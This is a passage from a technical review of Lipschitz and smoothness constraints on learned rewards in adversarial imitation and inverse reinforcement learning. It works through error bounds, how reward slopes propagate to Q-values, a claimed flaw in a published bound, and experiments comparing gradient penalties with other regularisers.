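An error in the learned reward can make the best policy look worse than it is and the chosen policy look better than it is. If the error is at most e at every state-action pair these two policies visit, each effect changes the estimated return by at most e/(1−γ), so the loss in true return is at most 2e/(1−γ). With e = 1.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 220. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound gives no useful guarantee even for the smoother reward. It guarantees a loss below 10 only if e is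 below 0.05. With both Lipschitz constants at 1 and a perfect fit at the data, every state-action pair that either policy visits would then have to lie within 0.025 of a data point.

The average reward error can bound the loss, in place of the maximum error, if the data cover the transitions the policies visit. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) proves this for finite state spaces. Let κ be the largest ratio of how often either policy visits a transition to how often that transition appears in the data. The loss is at most 2κ/(1−γ) times the average difference between the two rewards on the data.

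In the example of the false peak on the track, the bound depends heavily on κ. With data spread evenly over ten metres, the average error is about 0.047. A policy that stays within a two-centimetre stretch visits it 500 times as often as the data do, so the bound is about 4,650, while the actual loss is about 65. For continuous spaces, Gleave and colleagues derive another bound that assumes Lipschitz rewards and includes a relaxed Wasserstein distance between the data and the states the policies visit. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) reuses this bound and states the Lipschitz condition for both rewards, so limiting only the learned reward is not enough to satisfy it.

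*STARC* (2023) objects that bounds of this kind limit the absolute loss rather than the loss relative to the total return available. A loss of 10 is small if policies' returns range from 0 to 1,000, but it is the largest possible loss if they range from 0 to 10. The Wasserstein bound on return has the same weakness.

### A discriminator has no true reward to fit

The off-data bound assumes the learned reward is nearly right at the data points. That is reasonable for a network trained on true reward labels, but a discriminator is trained without them. Its ideal logit only compares how often the expert and the learner visit a point, so it can be far from the true reward even where data are plentiful. Suppose the expert parks at the far end of the ten-metre track while the learner spends its time evenly along it. An ideal discriminator without a slope limit gives the points at 2 metres and 9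 metres the same low score, although their true rewards differ by 0.7.

Gleave and colleagues measured the gap in a simulated maze. Their distance runs from 0 to 1 and ignores differences due to rescaling or shaping terms that leave policy rankings unchanged. They computed it on data from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. They also trained policies on each reward and scored them with the true reward. Policies trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

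| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

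The adversarial rewards, from the method of Fu and colleagues, were far from the true reward even on the expert's own data, so their ε is large even at zero distance from the data. The comparison did not vary a slope limit, so it does not show whether such a limit would have narrowed the gap.

The Mirage reward has the opposite problem. It almost equalled the true reward on the expert's data and was close on random data, and its error showed up only on the mixture. Yet the policy trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the adversarial rewards.

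### Rescaling and shaping

Rescaling a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, so a slope limit alone rules out no behaviour. Dividing the false reward on the track by 47 lowers its Lipschitz constant to about 1, but the peak is still five times as high as the reward at the far end, and the robot still stops at the peak.

A Lipschitz limit has an effect only if something else fixes the reward's scale. In the off-data bound, the fit at the data points fixes it, since a reward divided by 47 would no longer match the true values there. In GAIL, the classification loss fixes it, because shrinking the logit makes the discriminator worse at distinguishing the expert from the learner.

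A bonus for randomness also makes the scale of the reward matter. With a bonus of weight 1, the best policy picks options in proportion to the exponential of their reward. In a single choice between the peak, with reward 5, and the far end, with reward 1, it picks the peak about 55 times as often. Dividing the rewards by 47 reduces that ratio to 1.09. But the division also weakens correct preferences. The policy originally picked the far end twice as often as a spot at 3 metres, and after the division it picks them almost equally often. A tighter slope limit can thus reduce exploitation simply by making the policy less sensitive to the reward.

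In the Wasserstein game without such a bonus, the critic's Lipschitz limit only sets the scale of the worst-case gap. Raising the limit from 1 to 10 multiplies every policy's gap by 10 but doesn't change how the policies rank.

Potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, causes a related problem. Let Φ be 0 on the first half of the track and 10 on the second. With γ = 0.99, crossing the middle earns an extra 9.9, and every later step in the second half earns 0.1 less. Over an endless run, the discounted gain and losses cancel exactly. The shaped reward jumps at 5 metres and the original has a slope of 0.1 everywhere, yet both define the same task, so smoothness depends on how the reward is written. This can help a slope-limited network, because a true reward that jumps may have a smooth equivalent that the network can learn.

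Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list all the changes to a reward that preserve its ranking of every policy: rescaling, shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average. They also warn against judging a reward by its numerical distance from the true one. Rewards of 0.001x and −0.001x are almost equal everywhere on the track, but a robot maximizing them would go to opposite ends. A small ε in the off-data bound is reassuring only if it is small compared with the variation in the true reward.

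### Many dimensions and sudden jumps

The bound also depends on the distance d to the nearest data point, which grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, and a grid splits each range in half, with one data point at the centre of each cell. The hopper's 11 state features would need 2,048 points, and the farthest state would still be 0.83 from the data. The humanoid's 376 features would need about 10¹¹³ points, and the farthest state would be 4.8 from the data. With ε = 0.1 and both constants at 1, the error at that distance could be as large as 9.8.

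A walking robot visits only a thin subset of such a cube because its joints move together, so the demonstrations may lie close to every state a normal gait visits. That helps as long as the policy walks normally. But a policy that exploits an error in the reward may leave this subset, and then the larger distances apply.

A true reward that jumps, for example when a task is completed or vehicles collide, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Neither the Wasserstein bound nor the off-data bound then gives any guarantee, unless the reward has a smooth equivalent. Even a smooth reward does not ensure smooth action values. Memarian and colleagues need a further condition on the environment's dynamics to ensure them.

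### How fragile inferred rewards are

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of how the expert's behaviour follows from the reward. The usual models assume that the expert acts either optimally or near-optimally with some randomness, but real people fit none of them exactly. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), analysed which departures from the model still lead to an equivalent reward. Skalse and Abate extend this analysis to how large the error in the inferred reward can be, using a distance between 0 and 1 that is 0 only when two rewards rank all policies the same way.

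Their first negative result concerns small errors in the observed policy. For any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, two rewards can produce almost identical policies but rank policies in nearly opposite order. On the track, the rewards 1 + 0.0001x and 1 − 0.0001x are an example. A somewhat random expert behaves almost the same under both, because the differences are too small to influence it much, but an optimal policy goes to the far end under the first and the near end under the second. A Lipschitz bound does not rule out such pairs, since both rewards have a constant of only 0.0001. Ruling them out would require a lower limit on how much the reward varies.

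If the algorithm assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5, or nearly 0.5, from the true one, meaning the two are almost unrelated. Suppose the algorithm assumes 0.99 and the correct value is 0.98. Adding 0.99Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward makes no difference under the assumed value, so the data cannot rule it out. Under the correct value, it is equivalent to adding 0.01Φ(next state), which dominates the true reward if Φ is large enough. A slightly wrong model of the environment's dynamics causes similar damage.

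A slope limit can help here. Suppose the reward network reads the next state, and its slope with respect to that state is at most 1 per metre. Then Φ can change by at most about 1.01 per metre, and the leftover by about 0.01. The true reward x/10 changes by 0.1 per metre, so the far end stays best. This works only if the true part keeps its size in the learned reward. If it shrinks to a hundredth of its strength, the leftover outweighs it again. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the class of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but add that the class must still contain the true reward.

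These theorems describe the worst case. The longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large reward errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. It also points out that imitation doesn't need the expert's true motives, as long as the inferred reward helps the learner copy the behaviour. These reward errors matter most when someone wants to reuse the reward or treat it as what the expert wants.

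### Learning from finite samples

All the bounds on behaviour so far use the expert's actual occupancy measure, but the learner has only a sample of it. For one fixed reward, the average over n independent demonstrations typically differs from the true average by an amount proportional to 1/√n. But the adversary searches the whole class of rewards for one on which the sample is unrepresentative. The larger the class, the more likely the adversary is to find such a reward, which is how a flexible discriminator memorises its demonstrations.

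A Lipschitz limit shrinks the class of possible rewards only a little in many dimensions. When a distribution is spread over N > 2 dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between it and a sample of n points typically shrinks only as n^(−1/N). With the hopper's 11 state features, halving that distance takes about 2,000 times as much data. Practical methods depend on further restrictions, such as the limited set of functions a network can learn, or on data that occupy far fewer dimensions than they have features.

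Regularisation can also mean limiting how far the reward moves in one update. Han, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the algorithm's estimate of the expert is unreliable and changes from round to round. Each update seeks a compromise between that estimate and the current policy, with less weight on the estimate over time. With a suitable schedule for this weight, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates. Their method outperformed an earlier regularised one in 30 of 32 benchmark configurations. It limits how much the reward changes between updates, but the reward may still be steep.

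In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, proved a faster rate for learning from samples. Earlier guarantees for adversarial imitation with general function classes needed about 100 times as many demonstrations and episodes of practice to cut the error tenfold. Their algorithm needs about ten times as many of each, even if the expert acts with some randomness. It keeps the policy close to a reference policy and adds a penalty on the squared reward,

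(α/2) · ( ω E_expert[r²] + (1 − ω) E_policy[r²] ),

summed over the steps of an episode, where α sets the strength and ω, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between expert and learner data. Without the penalty, the adversary's objective is linear in the reward, and sampling noise can push the best reward a long way. The squared term curves the objective, which gives it a definite peak and lets the proof absorb much of the noise.

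The faster rate applies to a version of the game that includes both penalties. It does not carry over directly to the ordinary gap in return between expert and learner, because the penalties shift the solution. The result is also not about slopes, since Zhou and colleagues state that their penalty controls the reward's size and need not make it smooth. The penalty weights the reward at each point by how often the expert or the learner visits that point, so a false peak that neither has visited is not penalized.

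## Theory: how reward smoothness carries over to long-term value

Reinforcement learning steers a policy towards high action values, not towards high immediate rewards. A slope limit on the reward therefore affects the policy only as far as it carries over to Q. In an environment without randomness, Q satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy takes there. A jump in the reward at (s, a) enters Q at full size, and a jump in Q at the next step enters with a factor of γ.

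### How a peak spreads

On the ten-metre track, the false peak at 3.5 metres gives a reward of 5 per step. Suppose the robot walks to the right in steps of 0.3 metres. It lands on the peak if it starts at 3.5 metres, 3.2 metres, 2.9 metres and so on. The value of this policy has a peak at each of those starting points, and the one at 0.5 metres, ten steps back, is still 90% as tall as the peak in the reward. A robot that stands still collects the same reward at every step, so its value has one peak, 100 times as tall and as steep as the peak in the reward.

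Off-policy methods usually learn Q by bootstrapping. They train a network to match r + γQ(s′, a′), where Q comes from a slightly older copy of the same network. If the copy overestimates the value of s′, the error enters the target for s, and later the targets for the states that lead to s. If every fit adds an error of e, the total can reach e/(1−γ), or 100e at γ = 0.99. Targets that sum ten rewards before using the estimate reduce this maximum to about 10.5e.

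The alternative to bootstrapping is to add up the rewards over a whole recorded run, so that the target contains no estimate. Blondé and colleagues argue that a long run dilutes a single reward peak, while bootstrapping passes it on undiminished. With a perfect fit, though, both methods would give the same Q, so the difference must come from fitting errors. The policy can add to the problem because it learns to choose actions with high Q, which draws it onto narrow peaks. The next targets then use the values at those peaks.

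### How steep Q can get

Let A, B and δ be the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and the reward, where the dynamics give the next state from the current state and action. If the current state-action pair changes by a small distance h, the next state changes by at most Ah and the next action by at most BAh. The next state-action pair therefore changes by at most A√(1+B²)·h.

Each later step multiplies the change by the same factor, so the reward k steps ahead has a slope of at most

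δ(A√(1+B²))ᵏ

with respect to the current state and action. Discounting these slopes and adding them up gives a bound on the slope of Q:

slope of Q ≤ δ / (1 − γA√(1+B²)),

provided that γA√(1+B²) is below 1. With A = 0.9, B = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 14δ.

If A rises to 1, the factor γA√(1+B²) becomes 1.03 and the infinite sum no longer converges. The bound is then about 780δ over 100 steps and more than 10¹⁵δ over 1,000 steps. Blondé and colleagues call this growth "compounding variations". The growth comes from the dynamics and the policy, so a smaller δ lowers the bound proportionally but cannot stop it from growing.

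A similar result is older than adversarial imitation. Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, allow random dynamics and use the Wasserstein-1 distance to measure how much the distribution of next states changes. If L_r, L_p and L_π are the constants of the reward, the dynamics and the policy, the value over n steps has a constant L_n that follows the rule

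L_{n+1} = L_r + γL_p(1 + L_π)L_n.

When γL_p(1+L_π) is below 1, these constants converge to L_r/(1 − γL_p(1+L_π)). The factor 1 + L_π replaces √(1+B²) because the distance between state-action pairs is here the sum of the state and action distances, not their Euclidean norm.

### An error in a published bound

Blondé and colleagues give a different formula for deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy. If γ²C is below 1, their theorem puts the slope of Q at no more than

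δ / √(1 − γ²C), with C = A² · max(1, B²).

This bound is too small. The gradient of Q is a sum of discounted reward gradients, one for each future step. The proof replaces the squared length of this sum with the sum of the squared lengths at equation 52, citing the triangle inequality, but that inequality applies to lengths, not their squares. For example, two gradients of length 1 that point the same way add up to a gradient of length 2, whose squared length is 4, while the sum of their squared lengths is 2. The step is valid if the gradients are at right angles, but the theorem's assumptions don't guarantee that.

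The result fails in a very simple environment. Suppose the state is a single number s that never changes, the policy always takes the same action, and the reward is δs. With γ = 0.99, Q is 100δs, so its slope is 100δ. Here A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, so the theorem limits the slope to about 7.1δ. The finite version of the theorem fails even for a two-step episode, where the true slope is 1.99δ but the bound is 1.41δ.

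An earlier lemma in the same proof contains the same error, which is why max(1, B²) appears instead of 1 + B². Suppose again that the state never changes, but the policy's action equals the state and the reward is δ(s + a)/√2. The next reward is then √2·δs, whose slope of √2·δ exceeds the lemma's limit of δ.

Both steps also appear in the journal version (Blondé et al., *Machine Learning*, 2022). Correcting them gives the bound derived above, δ/(1 − γA√(1+B²)), which equals the true slope of 100δ in the first example. For a policy that always takes the same action, the two formulas compare as follows.

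| γA | Published bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.15δ | 2δ |
| 0.90 | 2.29δ | 10δ |
| 0.99 | 7.09δ | 100δ |

The corrected condition is also stricter. With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, it requires A below 0.71, whereas the published theorem covers any A below 1.01. When the dynamics and the policy do not amplify small changes too much, a Lipschitz reward still gives a Lipschitz Q, and halving δ still halves the bound. The error does not affect the experiments, which measured returns without using the formula.

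Even the corrected bound applies only to the exact Q-function of the learned reward. Training updates the policy using a network's estimate of Q, which can be steeper than the exact function. The bound also assumes that the reward's slope limit holds along every trajectory, which a gradient penalty cannot ensure.

### How rarely the condition holds

Blondé and colleagues define A through the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A simulated robot's state changes little in one time step, so the matrix of slopes from one state to the next is close to the identity matrix. The hopper's state has 11 dimensions, so the identity's norm is √11, or about 3.3. That alone makes γ²C about 10.8, but the theorem requires a value below 1. For the humanoid, which has 376 state features, the norm is about 19.

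The derivation works equally well with the spectral norm, which is just 1 for the identity, but the condition is still hard to meet. With A = 1 and γ = 0.99, B must stay below about 0.14, so the policy can barely react to the state. A will usually be above 1, because the action also affects the next state.

Contacts make the slopes larger still. When a foot is just above the ground, a tiny difference in height determines whether it strikes during the next time step, and the strike changes the joint speeds abruptly. In one hopper experiment, Blondé and colleagues lowered the reward wherever a learned model of the dynamics had a Frobenius norm above a threshold of 6 or 7. If the norm were 6 at every step, the bound would allow the discounted reward ten steps ahead to be 55 million times as steep as the reward itself.

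Q is not necessarily steep when the condition fails, as Rachelson and Lagoudakis point out. The bound uses only the sizes of A and B, so it treats every policy response as amplifying a disturbance, even one that corrects it. For example, if the next state is s + a and the policy is a = −0.5s, each step halves any disturbance. But A is √2 and B is 0.5, so γA√(1+B²) is 1.57 and the bound is infinite. Tracking the disturbance through the actual system shows that the slope of Q is at most 4.1δ.

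In other systems, Q really is steep even though the reward is smooth. Suppose a ball starts near the top of a ridge at position 0, and each step multiplies its position by 1.1 until it comes to rest at 1 or −1. The reward equals the position, so its slope is 1. With γ = 0.99, starting at 0.001 gives a return of about 54, and starting at −0.001 gives about −54. The slope of the value function grows without limit closer to the top, so the function has no finite Lipschitz constant. Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021) show that Lipschitz continuity of Q fails in many typical domains. They propose a coarser definition of smoothness that applies more widely and gives significantly tighter bounds on Q.

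### A bound for the optimal policy

Memarian and colleagues want policies that tolerate sensor noise, so they study how Q changes with the state alone. Their theorem allows random dynamics and concerns Q*, the action value of an optimal policy. The reward depends only on the state and has Lipschitz constant L. The main assumption compares two small changes to the same state feature, one made now and one made a step later. The change made now may affect the expected reward at any future time at most C times as much as the later change would. For a state with N features, the theorem then gives

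slope of Q* ≤ √N · L · (1 + γC + (γC)² + …),

which equals √N·L/(1 − γC) when γC is below 1. With C = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100L for one feature, 332L for the hopper's 11 and about 1,940L for the humanoid's 376. The proof adds up absolute values before squaring anything, so it avoids the error at equation 52.

In one respect, the assumption is easier to meet than a limit on A and B, because corrections by the optimal policy can lower C. For deterministic dynamics and one state feature, the assumption holds if the map from one state to the next under that policy has a Lipschitz constant of at most C. If each step under the policy halves any disturbance, C can be 0.5.

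When the state has several features, the assumption excludes much of ordinary mechanics. Suppose the state consists of a position and a speed, the next position is the current one plus 0.1 times the speed, and the reward depends only on position. Changing the current speed changes the next position and therefore the next reward, but changing the speed one step later does not affect that reward. The assumption would then require a nonzero number to be at most C times zero, which is impossible for any C. It fails here because the theorem tracks each feature separately, while a change in a moving body's speed soon changes its position.

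The proof also has a gap at the first step. Q* holds the first action fixed, but the assumption lets that action vary with the state. Suppose the state s and the next state s + a both lie between −1 and 1, and the reward is −s²/2, so L = 1. The best policy moves to state 0 in one step, after which the starting state has no effect on the reward. C can therefore be 0, and the theorem limits the slope of Q* to 1. But if the first action is fixed at 0 and the starting state is 1, the next state is also 1, and the true slope is 1.99. A separate limit on the first step would repair the proof.

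The best action can change suddenly even when Q* is smooth. If moving right is worth s and moving left is worth −s, the values have slopes of 1 and −1, but the best action flips at s = 0. A smooth Q* therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth policy, though Memarian and colleagues expect it to lead to one and test this by adding noise to observations.

Rachelson and Lagoudakis give a more limited guarantee. If the best action in a state beats the second best by Δ, and Q has Lipschitz constant L_Q, the same action remains best at every state within a distance of

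Δ / (2L_Q).

With Δ = 1 and L_Q = 100, this distance is 0.005. Where two actions tie, it is zero.

### Scaling the reward down

In section 6.5 of their paper, Blondé and colleagues propose tightening the bound on Q by multiplying the learned reward at time t by a number κ_t between 0 and 1. If no κ_t exceeds κ, the bound on the slope of Q is also multiplied by κ. They name the method PURPLE and call the resulting Q "provably more robust", again meaning that it has a smaller Lipschitz constant. However, if κ_t is the same at every step, the method only rescales the reward, so a policy that exploited the original reward will exploit the scaled one too.

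They also derive a version that cancels compounding variations completely. It divides the reward k steps ahead by the growth that the dynamics and the policy could have caused by then, which gives a bound of δ/√(1−γ²). The error at equation 52 carries over to this formula. With the corrected growth factor A√(1+B²) in the scaling, the bound is δ/(1−γ), or 100δ at γ = 0.99.

That scaling amounts to a much steeper discount. If the growth factor is 6 per step, the effective discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.165, and the reward ten steps ahead shrinks to about a sixty-millionth of its original size before the usual discount is applied. Q becomes smooth because rewards beyond the next few steps contribute almost nothing to it, so training a policy on it would do little to discourage a fall one second away.

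The version that they tested on the hopper uses a learned model of the dynamics. The model's slope at the current state and action determines the scaling:

κ_t = max(κ_min, exp(−α · max(0, slope − τ)² / σ)).

Here τ is the threshold of 6 or 7, α sets the strength, σ is a running estimate of the spread of the squared excess, and κ_min keeps the reward from vanishing. The policies reached the same return as without the scaling and spent their time where the model's slopes were lower. Computing these slopes took a lot of computation, and τ had to be tuned separately for each environment.

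The scaling theorem does not cover this version because it requires κ_t to be independent of the state and action. When κ_t varies with the state, its slope contributes to the slope of the scaled reward. If κ_t drops from 1 to 0.1 over a distance of 0.01 where the reward is 1, the scaled reward has an average slope of 90 there. Shrinking the reward in a region discourages the policy from entering it only when the reward is positive, as with GAIL's −log(1−D). Shrinking a negative reward, such as log D, brings it closer to zero and makes the region more attractive.

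Blondé and colleagues mention another possible scaling, which lowers the reward wherever the discriminator's slope exceeds its limit. They consider it unnecessary because the gradient penalty already kept the slope within the limit at the states and actions they measured. It would also be a poor defence against a false peak in the reward, because a smooth peak is steep on its sides but flat at the top, so the scaling would leave the highest false reward unchanged.

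### A smooth Q for a wrong reward

A limit on the slope of Q matters for training stability because many off-policy methods improve the policy by following the gradient of Q with respect to the action. Blondé and colleagues tried smoothing Q directly by adding small random noise to the next action in each target, which they argue is equivalent to penalizing the slope of Q with respect to actions. Training still failed without a gradient penalty on the discriminator, and they conclude that the reward itself has to be smooth. The evidence for this is limited, because the noise smooths Q only across actions, and Q can still change sharply between states.

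A smooth Q protects less against reward exploitation than the reward's slope limit might suggest, because a policy that stays at one spot collects the reward error there at every step. At γ = 0.99, a reward that is 0.5 too high at each step makes the policy's learned return 50 too high.

The derivation also applies to the error itself. For a fixed policy, the error in Q is the discounted sum of the reward errors along its path. If the true reward has constant L*, the reward error has a slope of at most δ + L*. When γA√(1+B²) is below 1, the error in Q therefore has a slope of at most

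(δ + L*) / (1 − γA√(1+B²)).

The error then changes gradually from one state to the next, but it can still be large. On the track, suppose the learned reward is the reversed 1 − x/10 instead of the true x/10. The reward error is 1 − x/5, which changes by only 0.2 per metre. For a robot that stands still, the error in Q is 100 − 20x, which runs from +100 at the near end to −100 at the far end. Both errors are zero at 5 metres, so someone who checked only that point would find the learned reward and its Q correct.

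## Experiments that add or remove the constraint

The obvious way to test a slope limit is to train the same learner with and without it and compare how well each version imitates the expert. Early successes with gradient penalties did not isolate the penalty's effect. Discriminator-actor-critic, the off-policy method of Kostrikov and colleagues, used a gradient penalty and needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL. But it also changed GAIL's policy learner, reused stored data and let the discriminator score the end of an episode, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the penalty. Blondé and colleagues removed only the penalty from SAM, a similar off-policy method from about the same time.

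### Removing the penalty

When SAM trains on a stored step, it recomputes that step's reward with the latest discriminator. The benchmark consists of simulated bodies, from a double pendulum with one motor to a humanoid with 17. The researchers trained the expert policies on the simulator's own score. Each learner received at most ten demonstrations of about 1,000 steps, thinned to every twentieth step, which leaves roughly 500 state-action pairs. A discriminator can easily memorise so few examples, so any regulariser has a good chance of helping here.

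The penalty had a target slope of 1 and a weight λ of 10. Each experiment used five base random seeds, with 16 parallel workers per seed. Blondé and colleagues count this as 80 seeds, but the 16 workers share one set of weights and average their gradients before every update, so each curve represents only five separately trained policies. Runs lasted a fixed 12 or 48 hours, which slightly disadvantages those with the penalty because it takes extra computation.

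Without the gradient penalty, the off-policy learner earned almost no reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more, but the learner still fell far short of the expert. With the gradient penalty, it came close to the expert's score, and label smoothing then added very little. The double pendulum, the easiest task, was the only one where the penalty made little difference. These gaps are too large to blame on chance, even with five policies per curve. Blondé and colleagues conclude that a locally Lipschitz reward is both necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance in their setup.

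The spectral normalisation result does not fit the conclusion that the constraint is sufficient. Spectral normalisation limits the slope of D to about 0.25, well below the gradient penalty's target of 1, yet the learner failed.

The reward may have been too flat. Suppose an expert state and a learner state are one unit apart. With spectral normalisation their logits can differ by at most 1, so D could be 0.62 for the expert and 0.38 for the learner, which gives rewards of 0.97 and 0.47. A slope limit of 1 on D would let the discriminator separate them almost completely. If this explanation is right, the learner needed a reward that was smooth but still steep enough to guide it towards the expert.

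On-policy GAIL reached peak performance without the penalty, and on the simulated ant and half-cheetah it did so sooner than with it. The penalty sped up learning on the hopper, the two-legged walker and especially the humanoid. Blondé and colleagues see this as support for their view that reward peaks are harmful because of bootstrapping, which off-policy learners rely on to estimate Q. But on-policy GAIL also differs in other ways. Its discriminator trains only on fresh data from the current policy, and it caps the size of each policy update. A cleaner test would change only how the learner estimates Q.

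### Where the penalty applies and how often the limit holds

Blondé and colleagues also compared the returns from three versions of the penalty. One samples points on lines between expert and learner data, and the other two, DRAGAN and NAGARD, use noise. All three closed much of the gap on almost every task. Sampling on lines generally gave the highest return and the steadiest training. DRAGAN and NAGARD became unstable on the walker and the half-cheetah after their returns peaked.

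Their explanation is that sampling on lines creates a path of gradually rising reward from the learner's current behaviour to the expert's, so each small improvement earns more reward. The noise-based penalties keep covering regions the policy will never revisit. This is plausible, but both noise-based versions used very large noise. Smaller noise would have concentrated the penalty near the data, and the comparison does not show whether that would have fixed the instability.

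Blondé and colleagues then varied λ from 0.001 to 10 in factors of ten and tracked their compliance score, which is 1 when the discriminator's slope is within its limit along the policy's path. With λ = 10, the score stayed at 1. With λ = 1, it was 1 on some tasks and slightly lower on others, and with λ = 0.001, it was mostly near 0. Across both experiments, settings with a higher score tended to give a higher return, so they call the score a good predictor of performance.

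This correlation does not show that the slope caused the improvement. Raising λ also makes it harder for the discriminator to memorise the demonstrations, which could improve the return by itself. The noise-based penalties also did fairly well, with scores between 0.1 and 0.7. If the slope were the same everywhere, those scores would correspond to slopes of about 2.5 and 1.6, so useful learning did not require keeping the slope within the limit of 1. The score is also a poor measure of how severe a violation is, because a slope of 4 already gives 0.0001, which looks the same on a plot as the score for a slope of 400.

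### A much wider search

Orsini and colleagues varied the regulariser along with the rest of the system. They trained more than 500,000 agents on five locomotion tasks and five tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand. The hand had to align a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each had two versions, one with demonstrations from humans and one with demonstrations from trained policies. Each learner received 11 demonstrations, again thinned to every twentieth step.

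In the main experiment, Orsini and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents, choosing 43 settings at random for each, including the reinforcement learning algorithm, the network sizes and the learning rates. For each regulariser, they reported the 95th percentile of performance. This is roughly what a researcher could expect from the best of 13 random configurations, since the chance that all 13 fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95¹³, or about one half.

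Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse, and performed about as well as one another. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and weight decay continually shrinks the weights towards zero. Both are standard ways to prevent memorisation in supervised learning, but Orsini and colleagues had not seen either used in adversarial imitation before. The ranking stayed the same when they chose the best settings for each regulariser separately.

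Regularisation brought little or no improvement on the hopper, walker, half-cheetah and ant tasks, and learners with no explicit regulariser performed excellently. Blondé and colleagues had found the penalty indispensable on the benchmark these tasks come from. Regularisation mattered more on the humanoid and hand tasks.

The discriminator's learning rate, which sets the size of its weight updates, may explain much of the disagreement. Without a regulariser, the best rate was 10⁻⁶, the lowest in the main experiment and 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy learner. Learners that used the gradient penalty, spectral normalisation, dropout, weight decay or mixup, which trains on blends of examples, were much less sensitive to the rate. A researcher who tried only one, more usual rate could therefore see the unregularised learner fail and the penalised one succeed. Orsini and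 colleagues criticise the earlier study for relying on one configuration. Rerunning SAM without a penalty and with a much lower discriminator learning rate would show whether the rate caused its failure.

If the penalty helps by making the learner work over a wider range of settings, it has practical value but isn't necessary. On a real robot, where every trial is expensive, that wider range could matter more than a small difference in the best achievable score.

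In some environments, including the ant, the regulariser's effect depended strongly on whether the discriminator's inputs were normalised. This may be one reason why spectral normalisation came first here but did poorly in SAM, whose discriminator received unnormalised states. The best weight for the gradient penalty was 1, lower than the 10 that kept SAM's discriminator fully within its limit. A target slope of 1 was slightly better than 0 on most tasks, but 0 was significantly better for hammering with human demonstrations.

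In their wide search, Orsini and colleagues scored each agent by averaging ten evaluations spread over training, so an agent that learns slowly but ends up better can score below one that learns quickly. To partly address this, they reran the best settings with 30 seeds and plotted the full learning curves, which confirmed that several regularisers do similarly well where regularisation helps.

Regularisation helped more with human demonstrations than with demonstrations from trained policies. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also worked better with human data. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a discriminator can more easily memorise the quirks of human behaviour, such as pauses before an action. On the two tasks with human data, the best regulariser in the final comparison was PUGAIL, which changes the discriminator's loss to treat the learner's data as unlabelled, since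 some of it may already look like the expert's. It does not limit the discriminator's slope. Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but they are the closest to how people would use imitation learning in practice.

### Do dropout and weight decay limit the slope too?

In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that the rival regularisers also limit the slope, but indirectly. They cite one result that dropout with rate r multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r, and another that weight decay in the last layer controls the constant of the whole network. They argue that mixup pushes a network to respond similarly to similar inputs. On this view, the wide search confirms that smoothness matters and adds more ways to achieve it.

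The argument is weaker for dropout than the formula suggests, because dropout sets no maximum slope. The best rates in the wide search were 50% on the inputs and 75% on the hidden units. In a network with one hidden layer, the formula would multiply the Lipschitz constant by 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125. But training can compensate by making the weights eight times larger, and many implementations scale up the remaining units during training to keep their average output the same.

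Weight decay has a clearer connection, because a layer's spectral norm cannot be large if all its weights are small. The best decay coefficient was 10, far above what is usual in supervised learning, so the weights probably stayed small. A very low learning rate could have a similar effect. With an optimiser such as Adam, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so at a rate of 10⁻⁶ a weight would move by at most about 0.1 in 100,000 updates.

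The problem with the reply is that almost anything that stops a classifier from memorising its data also tends to make its output less steep, so either change could be the cause of better training. Zhou and colleagues prove that a penalty on the squared reward helps with finite samples even though it need not make the reward smooth. In theory, then, imitation can improve in at least one way that does not depend on the slope.

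As a first test, researchers could train separate learners with dropout, weight decay, a slow discriminator or a gradient penalty, tune them to reach the same true return, and measure how steep each learned reward is along the policy's path. Dividing the slope by the spread of the reward would keep rescaling from affecting the comparison. If learners with dropout did equally well on rewards ten times steeper than those learned with a gradient penalty, it would be hard to argue that dropout works by limiting the slope.

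A more direct test would make a good reward steep without making it less accurate. For instance, adding 0.05·sin(1000x) to a learned reward changes its value by at most 0.05 but can add up to 50 to its slope. The discriminator would be no better at memorising its data, so a collapse in training would suggest that the steep slope caused it. If training continued normally, reduced memorisation would be the more likely explanation for the benefit of gradient penalties. The experiment should include ripples of several widths, since a Q network may average out very narrow ones.

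### Limiting information instead

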